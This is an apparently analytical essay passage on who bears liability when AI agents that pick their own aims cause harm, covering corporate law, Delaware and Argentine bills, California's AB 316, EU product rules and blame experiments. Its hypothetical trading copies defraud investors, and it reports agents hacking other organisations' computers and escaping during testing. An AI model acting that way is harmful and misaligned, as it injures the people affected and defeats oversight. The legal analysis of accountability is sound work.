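The law distinguishes several parties that people often lump together as "the company". The *founders* register the company and write its rules. The *owners* hold the shares and normally choose the *directors*, who oversee its management. The *company* itself owes the debts. In a small firm one person may be founder, owner and director, while in an old firm the founders may all be dead.

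Founders have little to answer for merely as founders once the company is running. A woman who started a bakery and sold it years ago would not expect to be sued if it poisoned a wedding party now. She is in the clear because somebody else took over the duty to keep the kitchen clean and the guests can pursue them, not because the bakery has aims of its own. If she had instead walked out with the ovens on and nobody in charge, she would have plenty to answer for.

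The laboratory is closer to the second case, because nobody took over when it stopped controlling the copies' goals. It could perhaps sell the copies to a competent firm that agreed to supervise them. That would be a better reason to release the laboratory from its duty to supervise than the copies' independence, though it would still be responsible for their design.

### What limited liability limits

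Owners who keep their shares have a different protection, *limited liability*, which means they normally lose no more than they put in. If a company has $100,000 and owes $1 million, its creditors share the $100,000 and normally can't collect the rest from the owners.

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel gave the standard economic case for limited liability in a 1985 article. A small investor doesn't have to watch the managers closely or worry about how rich the other shareholders are. She can spread her savings over a hundred companies without the risk that any one company's debts will ruin her. Shares are also easier to trade, since their value doesn't depend on the wealth of whoever holds them.

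The cost falls on creditors, some of whom can protect themselves. A bank can charge more interest or insist on a personal guarantee from the owner, but a pedestrian hit by a company's van has no chance to negotiate beforehand. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued in 1991 that shareholders should therefore pay the damages in full, each in proportion to their holding, when a company injures people like the pedestrian.

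None of these arguments depends on whether the company acts for itself. In the leading English case, *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897), a boot manufacturer had sold his business to a company in which he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares. His wife and children held the other six. The company was not independent of him in practice, but the House of Lords still held that he was not liable for its debts.

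An organisation can also run on its own software without protecting the people behind it from liability. A *decentralised autonomous organisation*, or DAO, is a body whose rules run as software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, a federal court in California found in 2023, in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, that such a body could be treated as a general partnership, which has no limited liability. Independence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for limited liability, which legislatures grant for economic reasons. Lawmakers could refuse to extend that privilege to a creator who cites companies as a precedent for removing accountability.

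Courts can also set the shield aside, which American lawyers call *piercing the corporate veil*. American courts look for owners who mixed the company's money with their own, ignored corporate formalities or gave the company far too little capital for its business, and they usually also require fraud or serious injustice. English courts are more reluctant, and since *Prest v Petrodel* (2013) they have pierced the veil only when someone uses a company to evade an obligation he already has.

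Victims don't need to pierce the corporate veil if the owner did something wrong himself. If the sole owner of a delivery company carelessly knocks down a cyclist while driving its van, he owes damages as the driver. In *Chandler v Cape plc* (2012), the English Court of Appeal held Cape liable to a man who had developed asbestosis after working for its subsidiary, because Cape had taken on its own duty to the subsidiary's workers and breached it.

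Limited liability therefore caps what owners pay for the company's debts but does not excuse their own wrongs. Even if liability for the fraud fell entirely on a company that the copy ran, releasing the copy carelessly would still be the laboratory's own wrong.

### Where the comparison fails

Joanna Bryson opposed making machines that people would have duties to. In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), she and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accept that lawmakers could make a robot a legal person, as they have with companies, but argue that it would be a bad idea. People could use the robot as a *liability shield*. If it wronged someone, it might have no money to compensate them, and a court might have no effective way to punish it.

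One of their examples is the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that tried to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. The creditors sued the member governments, but the House of Lords held in 1989 that the council alone owed the debts.

The Tin Council at least had people running it, as companies do. A fine costs shareholders money, shareholders can replace the directors, and a director who takes part in a fraud may go to prison. These threats influence a company because they affect the people who make its decisions. If a trading copy runs the company, there may be nobody between the owner and the fraud. Shielding owners is tolerable partly because there are usually managers to pursue, so replacing the managers with software weakens the case for the shield. Admittedly, human managers often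 have too little money to pay large claims, and software can keep a better record of its decisions than they do. But a good record is useful only if it leads to someone who can pay or change something.

The other difference is that AI entities are cheap to copy. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, who treats personhood for AI as a grant of limited liability and asks when it leaves anyone with a reason to be careful. Since creating an AI entity costs almost nothing, an owner can divide a business among many of them, each with very little money.

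Under the earlier figures, each copy has $100,000 in funds and a fraud costs $1 million. If one company holds all 200 copies, it has $20 million and can pay for the two frauds it should expect each year. If each copy has its own company, the victims of a fraud can recover only $100,000.

| | One company, copies go wrong independently | 200 companies, copies go wrong independently | One company, all the copies cheat or none do |
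|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to investors per year, before compensation | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected compensation per year | $2 million | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected loss left with investors per year | almost nothing | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |

Splitting the business cuts the expected bill by 90% without making the copies any safer. It also makes safety a worse investment. The extra year of work would prevent $1.8 million of losses a year by reducing each copy's risk from 1% to 0.1%. If the work costs $1 million, a company that pays for every fraud recovers the money in about seven months, while a company that splits the business 200 ways needs more than five and a half years.

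Owners were splitting businesses into small companies to limit their liability long before AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man had been injured by a New York taxi belonging to one of ten companies in which the defendant held shares. Each company had two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that splitting up the fleet and insuring it so lightly were not enough on their own to make the shareholder pay. Zucca finds that even companies with a few units each keep most of their owners' protection from liability. The trading figures fit this finding, since the victims of one fraud would still be $800,000 short if each company had two copies of the agent.

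The last column of the table shows another of Zucca's points. If all the copies run on the same faulty model, a single defect can make every one of them cheat. There is a 1% chance of that each year, and the losses would be $200 million. Putting the copies in one company doesn't help in this case, because the company's $20 million covers only a tenth of the harm. Zucca concludes that the model developer's incentive matters most, and that under current rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause. He compares the arrangement to a securitisation, in which a lender packages its loans and sells them to investors. The developer is like the lender, and the victims are like investors who never chose to buy and can't set a price.

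Capital rules may not solve this. Insurance regulators use a 99.5% standard, which means holding roughly enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If the chance of every copy cheating together were 0.4%, a company could meet that standard while holding no capital against a resulting $200 million loss, and it would gain nothing under the rule by reducing the chance further. Zucca proposes adding up liability across entities under common control, making developers liable for defects in their models and requiring capital to cover that liability, and judging capital rules partly by the incentives they create. A legal person for each copy could therefore leave the party best able to prevent the frauds with little financial reason to do so. This argument is about efficient care, so it doesn't show who deserves blame.

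### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Two legislatures may soon have to decide how much of the corporate bargain to offer AI-run companies. In Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, a state committee proposed a bill in June 2026 to create the *artificial intelligence company*, or AIC. An AI agent would manage each AIC, which would have exactly one owner, called its *member*. AICs would exist only inside a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial in which officials can waive some rules. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill in the General Assembly. Spotlight Delaware expects that to happen in 2027.

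Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make the sponsors' case in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the private side of the project, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that a legal identity gives responsibility and damages "a defined target", makes the agent's conduct traceable, and keeps business from moving offshore to places no court can reach. Spotlight Delaware reports that Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state committee, said the bank Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to share-trading platforms, and that nobody is clearly accountable when such agents go wrong.

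Having someone to pursue matters most when there would otherwise be no one, as with the ownerless agents that *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* warns about, but the defrauded investors can already pursue the laboratory. For them, an AIC could add money set aside in advance and a record of what the copy did. It would also give the laboratory a shield from liability, which the bill's principal drafter described to Spotlight Delaware as the incentive to take part. The state has a financial interest too, since taxes and fees from companies supply about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the committee that a new type of company would bring in more.

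The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) gives owners only a limited shield. The AIC's debts are its own, and a member does not owe them "solely by reason of being or acting as a member". Creditors also can't hold the member liable by arguing that the AIC was merely its instrument or agent, provided that the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time of the conduct in question. Even then, the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or if it caused or allowed the AIC to do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The member can also be liable under other laws for its own conduct.

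The bill also presumes that an AI agent knows whatever it can derive from its training, and that it intends both its acts and the consequences an ordinarily prudent person would foresee. Investors who sued an AIC for fraud would therefore not have to start by proving that the copy could intend anything. This would help them recover money, but it would not establish whether the copy deserves blame.

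The trading copies might not qualify, because the bill defines an AI agent as software that acts on "specific, predetermined goals" and the copies choose their own. The laboratory could call "find worthwhile aims and pursue them lawfully" a predetermined goal, just as one could call satisfying curiosity the final goal of the agent that hopped around its monument, but it is hardly a specific one. The rule about stated purposes would also cause trouble. A copy registered to trade shares might decide that it wants a shipping line. The laboratory would then lose its protection if it let the copy carry on after it should have noticed. This rule puts the bill closer to the increase claim than to the removal claim, since the further an agent's aims are likely to move from its stated purpose, the more its owner risks by leaving it unsupervised.

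### Argentina's companies without people

In a broader proposal, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 that would replace the country's 1972 companies law and allow companies that algorithms or AI operate without human workers. These companies would have to include "Automated" in their names, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a note by the law firm Marval. President Javier Milei has argued for extending limited liability to them because it made the Industrial Revolution possible, according to PYMNTS. He cited the *Sarcuni* ruling as evidence that existing law does not suit autonomous entities.

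The bill has moved slowly. The first Senate hearing, on 24 June, ended without a committee report (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The government's allies revived the bill in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*), and the specialists who then spoke to the committee disagreed about it (La Prensa, 2026, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*). It had still not become law in late September, when experts told the news agency EFE that it would turn Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity" (ABC Color, 2026, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*).

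The bill involves more people than its supporters or critics tend to mention. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, points out that even the bill's most autonomous company format, modelled on a DAO, needs a human representative to sign for it. It also needs a human *promoter*, who sets up the company and has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

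The promoter bears unlimited liability only briefly, until the company is properly registered and takes over those obligations. After that, the company pays from its own assets for the harm it does, including harm that its software causes. The administrators, who must be human, are personally liable if they act with intent to harm, abuse their powers, or break the law, the company's rules or their instructions. The promoter is therefore in much the same position as the woman who sold her bakery, except that the people who take over may have very little influence on how the software behaves.

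### A fraud bigger than the company

Suppose a copy runs a company with $100,000 and somehow counts as an AI agent under the Delaware bill. A year after registration, it defrauds the company's investors of $1 million. The investors are organisations such as pension funds, because the sandbox does not allow dealings with individuals.

The Delaware bill requires the laboratory, as the AIC's member, to add capital whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce that duty. Without the duty, the investors would share $100,000 and lose the rest. To be adequately capitalised, an AIC needs, among other things, assets greater than its debts plus a minimum that the Secretary of State sets. If the minimum is $50,000, the company meets this requirement before the fraud, when it has $100,000 and no debts. Afterwards it owes $1 million, so it needs more than $1,050,000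 and is over $950,000 short. If the investors can make the laboratory supply that sum, they recover everything, and the shield does not protect the laboratory.

It's unclear whether the drafters intended this. Under the clause that creates the shield, the member can't be made to pay the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" solely because it is the member. A court would have to decide whether the duty to add capital is a separate reason to make it pay. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the shield as failing when a member doesn't capitalise its company, which favours the investors. The principal drafter's comparison with an ordinary limited liability company favours the laboratory. The answer is worth $900,000 to the investors, and the General Assembly could settle the question with a one-sentence amendment.

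Applicants to the sandbox must themselves be Delaware entities, so the laboratory could also form a holding company to be the member. The duty to add capital would then fall on the holding company, whose own limited liability would protect the laboratory. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalised, which limits this tactic but may not prevent it, because a sum that looks adequate before a fraud can be far too small after one.

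| Rules that apply | Investors recover | Investors lose |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware, if the shield prevails | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| Delaware, if investors can enforce the duty to add capital against the laboratory | $1 million | nothing |
| Delaware, if they can enforce it only against a holding company with $200,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| Argentina, if the administrators did nothing wrong | $100,000 | $900,000 |

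These figures cover only the company's debt. The investors could also sue the laboratory for carelessly releasing a copy that it knew might commit fraud, and the Delaware bill does not bar such a suit. The laboratory would probably reply that it was "acting as a member" when it put the copy in charge of an AIC, which the shield covers. That reply is plausible for the appointment but weak for the training, which the laboratory did as the copy's developer. A laboratory that sold its copies to other firms would not be a member of those firms, so the shield would not protect it, and the investors' claim would depend on ordinary product liability law.

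The investors might also want to know what happened, as well as recover money. The Delaware bill should make this easier because it requires the agent to document every action. But the records that the laboratory gave the sandbox's officials, including its own description of the risks, would be exempt from public disclosure. The investors would have to go to court to see whether the laboratory had written down the 1%.

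## How courts and statutes treat the defence that the machine acted on its own

If the investors sued, the laboratory could plead that the copy acted on its own. The best-known case in which a company argued anything like this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they couldn't. Moffatt flew to Toronto and back at full price, applied for the refund, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline, which admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but did not pay.

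Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

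The decision is a weak precedent. A small-claims tribunal doesn't bind the courts, and this one worked from written submissions, with Moffatt acting alone and an employee acting for the airline. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) notes that there was apparently no evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who had designed it. So the ruling concerns a company that used a chatbot, and perhaps not the company that made it. Nobody showed that the chatbot had aims of its own. It is easier to call a chatbot part of a website than a trading copy that has its own account and the goal of acquiring a shipping line. Rivers also held the airline liable for its own carelessness, not for whatever the chatbot did.

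### California's ban on the plea

In October 2025, California's governor signed AB 316, a bill to rule out the defence. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for the final debate, cited *Moffatt* as an attempt at the defence and reported no known case in which a defendant had used it successfully. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, quotes Krell, who wrote the bill, calling it "a simple but powerful guardrail".

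California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Its definition of AI includes systems with any level of autonomy, so the rule applies to the maker of an agent with its own final goals just as it does to the maker of a chatbot.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as barring all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The legislature responded by amending the bill to keep every other defence. A defendant can still offer evidence about causation, the foreseeability of the harm, and the fault of "any other person or entity".

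Losing this defence doesn't make the laboratory liable. In an ordinary negligence claim, the investors would still have to prove that the laboratory failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss, so a careful laboratory could win without arguing that the copy acted on its own.

Under the statute, a defendant can't argue that the copy acted autonomously, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the copy did. The same record of a copy forming a strange new aim might support both arguments. California has in effect rejected the view that independence by itself excuses a creator, while leaving room for Matthias's argument that creators can't answer for what they couldn't predict. That argument would be weak for our laboratory because it had written down the 1%. But foreseeability could be a serious obstacle for many victims, especially if the agent did harm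 in a way nobody had thought of.

The words "or entity" may also cause trouble. If a copy ran one of the AI-managed companies that Delaware is considering, the laboratory could try to blame the company. The legislature presumably had people and ordinary businesses in mind, but the company would still be an entity.

Other states have no such statute, though their courts might reach the same result. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Stanford white paper's argument that autonomy alone should not create a responsibility gap in civil law.

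### Europe's rule for products that change after release

The European Union's 2024 *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) does more for some victims because they only have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, not that anyone was careless. Software, including AI, counts as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or the law requires.

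In judging this, courts must consider how a product's ability to learn affects its safety. The 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), already listed the ability "to continue to learn after deployment", and the final text adds the ability to acquire new features. One of its recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain a directive's purpose) bases this on people's legitimate expectation that manufacturers will design software to prevent hazardous behaviour. A manufacturer that designs a product to be capable of unexpected behaviour therefore "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

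This recital is the clearest statement in European law that a manufacturer can't excuse itself by pointing to the freedom it built into its product. Recitals only help courts interpret the binding articles, and those still require a defect, so the manufacturer isn't liable for every harm the product does, although the recital read on its own seems to imply that it is.

Take a household robot that forms its own aims and, a year after its sale, scalds a visitor. The manufacturer would have several possible defences:

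- *The defect probably didn't exist when the robot went on sale.* This isn't available if the defect comes from software that was still within the manufacturer's control, which includes having the ability to send updates.
- *Nobody could have discovered the defect.* The manufacturer must show that the most advanced scientific knowledge available was not enough, and member states can remove this defence in limited circumstances.
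- *The visitor was partly at fault.* A court can reduce the compensation or refuse it.

A manufacturer that had given up all power to update the robot might try to use the first defence by arguing that the dangerous aim appeared only later. It would be strange if giving up that power improved the manufacturer's legal position. The better answer is probably that the defect was the robot's capacity to develop dangerous aims, which it already had when it was sold.

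The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect is a more serious gap. Our laboratory couldn't use it to excuse a risk that it had estimated itself. However, a maker of agents whose aims nobody can predict might have a good case if the court described the defect as the particular aim the agent formed, which may have been undiscoverable, but not if the court described it as a tendency to form harmful aims, which was well known. Whether the laboratory could have foreseen a fraud depended on the same choice of description.

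The Directive would not help our investors. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data suffered by individuals, but not purely financial losses. It also doesn't cover most products now in use. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under rules from 1985, which didn't make clear whether software was a product.

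The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for people who sue on the basis of fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Investors who lost money to a trading copy would therefore depend mostly on the law of each member state.

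### Elephants, clerks and dogs

Courts dealt with property that makes its own choices long before software existed. Under the traditional common law, the keeper of a tame animal, such as a dog, was strictly liable only if he knew that particular animal was dangerous, while the keeper of a wild animal was strictly liable even if it had always been gentle. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which ran after it and knocked down a booth with a performer inside. The English judge accepted that the elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but the circus still had to pay damages because the law classed elephants as wild animals.

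Nobody in these cases thought that the animal's will excused its keeper. The law has a special rule for animals because they can act for themselves. The distinction between tame and wild also affects how much a copy's good record should count. If the trading copies are like dogs, the laboratory can rely on each copy's honest years until it has reason to know better, and the first fraud would be evidence about the other 199. If they are like elephants, a clean record makes no difference. A risk of 1% a year doesn't show which animal the copies resemble, because many ordinary dogs also bite.

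The comparison is limited because animal law mostly concerns keepers. A postman bitten by a dog sues its owner, not the breeder who chose its parents. The laboratory both bred the copies and keeps them, so it can't use this distinction to avoid liability, but a laboratory that sold its copies might be able to.

Employment law offers a closer parallel to the fraud, because employees understand what they are doing. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a solicitors' clerk tricked a widow into signing over two cottages and kept the proceeds. He acted entirely for his own benefit, yet the House of Lords held the firm liable because it had put him in a position to deal with clients on its behalf. So someone who entrusts a business to an agent can be liable even when the agent pursues its own aims. The rule would apply more readily to a copy that traded for the laboratory than to one that traded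 for itself.

*Acting with AI* (2026) tries to match existing legal rules to different kinds of agent. It applies the ordinary law on defective products and warnings to AI that people use purely as a tool. For AI that plans together with its user, it uses the control test that courts apply to independent contractors. It treats "autonomous drift" as a separate category, and the trading copies seem closest to that.

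At Harvard, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain have gone back to animals. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes their "canine agentic framework", which draws on medieval English law and sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone answers for them:

| | Someone answers for it | Nobody clearly answers for it |
|---|---|---|
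| Less dangerous | *Pomeranian*: a New York City chatbot that told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips | *Fox*: an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and altered |
| More dangerous | *Pit bull*: a system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first | *Wolf*: a network of agents that earn money and create further agents, with no identifiable owner |

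In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock compares AI agents to dogs and wolves. The owners of Pomeranians and pit bulls pay for the harm their dogs do, though pit bulls need closer regulation. Agents that resemble wolves are harder to deal with. Weinstock accepts that if his agent makes another agent, he is still responsible for the second one, but he expects that there will eventually be thousands of layers of agents with no traceable link to a human being. He proposes taming them, for example by having a bank's website turn away any agent without the digital equivalent of a dog collar that identifies its owner.

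The scheme is useful for deciding what to do about an agent that is already loose, but less useful for deciding who should answer for releasing it, because an AI agent, unlike a wolf, has a maker. Weinstock's example of a fox sounds like the agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, but that agent had an anonymous person behind it, which makes it a stray whose owner is hiding. Farrar does say that a creator might still be liable for a fox after deliberately sharing a malicious model or acting with extreme carelessness. That standard seems rather generous to a creator that set out to make its agents independent.

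### Crimes without a criminal

Civil law can make a company pay without proof that anyone meant harm, but most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. *R v Chail* (2023) illustrates the difficulty. Jaswant Singh Chail told an AI companion called Sarai that he planned to kill the Queen. It called the plan "very wise", and when he had doubts it assured him he could do it. He was later arrested with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that a human friend who had said these things would probably have been guilty of encouraging the crime. Sarai could not be guilty because, in law, it had no mind. The judge did not consider the liability of the company that ran it.

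American senators took up the same problem at a hearing on 30 September 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, warned that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, since legislators wrote them for human offenders. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, treated agents as products and said that "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" if a recklessly made one shuts down a bank or a hospital.

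Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy propose an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the main federal law against hacking. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), gives the most detailed account. Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would face both if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. Murphy said that executives might go to prison. Early reports differ on whether the bill had been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that it had, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described it as planned.

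Under this bill, it would make no difference whether an agent chose to hack for reasons of its own. The prosecutor would look at what the developer knew and what it did about it. That avoids the puzzle about the agent's mind, but "should have known" is the language of negligence. Danaher thinks ordinary negligence is too slight a fault to justify retribution. On that view, a fine on the company would be easier to defend than a prison sentence. The bill also covers only hacking, so it wouldn't reach a copy that lied to its investors without breaking into anything.

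Other proposals would extend civil liability. Ohm suggested strict liability for developers and deployers when a cyber incident involving AI kills or seriously injures someone. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin in 2025, would classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Lori Trahan, in the House, has drafted a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Our investors would be such third parties if they had never dealt with the laboratory.

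Some states have barred AI from being a legal person. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Such a ban stops a company from redirecting victims' lawsuits to the machine, but it doesn't establish whom they can sue instead. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), thinks the argument over personhood misses the point. Companies, Hindu idols and rivers have been legal persons, and each had human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. She thinks the law should insist on having such officeholders. A state could ban AI personhood and still have agents with nobody in that position.

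### Agents that do harm before their release

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers an agent that escapes while its maker is still testing it. The Act exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think this exemption means the Act does not apply to the recent break-ins.

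The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a regulator could argue that agents that reached other people's computers were in the real world, even if their makers believed otherwise. The makers could reply that the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and that escaping was not the agents' intended purpose. That reading fits the wording quite well, but it would exempt a company that loses an agent by accident from rules that bind a company running a planned trial. The exemption also fits poorly if the agents ran on a model that the company was already selling.

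This matters a good deal to a creator of independent agents, because it may know least about its agents' goals before release. Even if the exemption applies, it removes only the Act's duties. An organisation whose computers the agents damaged could still sue under national law.

### What stricter liability might cost

The main argument against stricter liability is that it discourages useful work along with dangerous work. In the 1980s, for example, lawsuits drove several American manufacturers out of the market for childhood vaccines and raised the price of the remaining vaccines, until Congress set up a fund to compensate injured children without proof of fault. In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont stopped supplying material for some medical implants after patients sued it over a jaw implant that another company had made. DuPont won most of those cases, but defending them cost far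 more than the sales were worth. The developer of a general-purpose model, which other companies put to thousands of uses, could reason in the same way.

A maker also receives only part of the benefit of what it makes. If it has to pay for all the harm, it may abandon something that would have been worth having. Suppose that the trading copies save other people $3 million a year by making markets work better, on top of what the laboratory earns. The fraud figures are the ones used earlier, and the rest are invented:

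| Per year | Copies that choose their own goals | Copies with fixed, lawful goals |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's earnings | $1.5 million | $1.4 million |
| Benefit to others | $3 million | $3 million |
| Losses from fraud | $2 million | $0.2 million |
| Laboratory's profit if a court finds it careful and it pays nothing | $1.5 million | $1.4 million |
| Laboratory's profit if it pays for every fraud | −$0.5 million | $1.2 million |

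Critics rightly point out that if independent copies were the only kind available, strict liability would stop a project that leaves everyone together $2.5 million better off. But with both kinds available, strict liability pushes the laboratory towards fixed goals, which leave everyone together $4.2 million better off. A negligence rule would do the same only if the court concluded that independence was not worth the extra frauds, which may be hard to judge. So how much benefit stricter liability prevents depends on whether the useful work needs agents with goals of their own. Trading probably doesn't, but it is less clear whether scientific research does, and the benefits of that research to other people could be very large.

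Republican senators at the September hearing were more worried about China. Joni Ernst said that the United States must keep innovating to avoid falling behind. This argument counts against anything that slows companies down, including careful testing, and would be stronger if someone showed that the liability in question slows them much. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that liability made cars safer and forced drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed. She thinks one of the law's main protections is that investors are reluctant to fund products that might bring ruinous lawsuits.

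Another objection is that nobody knows enough yet to write good rules. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues that no one can anticipate all the complications of agents acting for users. This is a stronger objection to elaborate schemes than to leaving the matter to judges, who can decide one case at a time. Ohm, who wants stricter liability, praises the common law for the same flexibility.

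Legislators could also make liability depend on the kind of agent. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), Jason Allen and Florian Gamper argue that liability must always end with a human being or a legal person such as a company. They would choose between ordinary fault, strict liability and outright prohibition according to how transparent, supervised and predictable a system is. An agent that picks its own final goals and trades without approval would fall short on at least two of these criteria. Its independence would therefore subject its creator to stricter rules, while the maker of a well-supervised system with a fixed purpose would be liable only when at fault.

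Another option is a compensation fund like the one for vaccines, which would spare both victims and makers a trial. The American fund gets its money from a small tax on each dose. But if AI companies paid a flat charge per agent, a company whose agents carried a 1% risk of fraud would pay as much per agent as one that had spent another year reducing the risk to 0.1%.

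## How people assign blame when an AI chooses its own aims

What happens to an AI's creator after a fraud depends a good deal on what jurors, customers and journalists believe about it. Psychologists study such beliefs by giving people short stories about an AI that does harm and asking whom they blame. The answers help predict whom people will blame, and so how much reason a laboratory has to be careful, but they can't establish who deserves the blame. A well-run survey in seventeenth-century Europe would have accurately recorded that many villagers blamed witches for failed harvests, even though the people accused had not caused them.

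The experiments in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) suggest that many people don't baulk at the idea of holding machines morally responsible. The paper quotes a contrary claim by the philosopher Sparrow, who wrote that "we typically baulk" at it.

### Choosing the means and choosing the goal

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about an AI that hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. In one version, a user told the AI to make money by breaking into the accounts. In another, he told it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chose hacking as the method. In a third, he mentioned wanting money for a political campaign but asked for nothing, and the AI, which had come to value influence, decided on its own to get rich by hacking. The AI in this third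 version is close to the highest grade of independence.

About 160 people each read one version. They rated Brown and the AI from 0 to 100 for causing the losses, for blame, and for how well each could have foreseen what happened. A later experiment added the AI's developer to the first two versions. The average ratings for blame were:

| What the AI chose | Developer in the story | User | AI | Developer |
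|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither means nor goal | None | 86.7 | 47.4 | – |
| The means | None | 49.7 | 73.7 | – |
| The means and the goal | None | 49.4 | 73.2 | – |
| Neither means nor goal | Ignored a warning from its own tests | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| The means | Did too little testing | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| The means and the goal | – | not tested | not tested | not tested |

When the AI chose the means, the user's blame fell by 37 points and the AI's rose by 26. Having the AI choose the goal as well barely changed either rating, although independence of goals matters a great deal in the philosophical argument. Ratings of causation and foresight followed the same pattern.

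Perhaps people look for whoever decided to commit the crime, which was the AI in both cases. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect, such as a ten-point difference, because the ratings varied widely and only about 55 people read each version.

Brown's blame rating of 49 is also odd, since he had only talked about his campaign. Some people may have assumed that a man who appears in a story about a crime must have done something wrong. His rating could have been lower, since people blamed the user less in later experiments.

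Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI told Brown to make money and he decided to hack the bank. People rated his blame at 93.9, compared with 73.7 for the AI that had made the same decision. If this holds more widely, the public would blame a trading copy that commits fraud less than a human trader who did the same, but would still blame it a good deal.

### Adding a negligent developer

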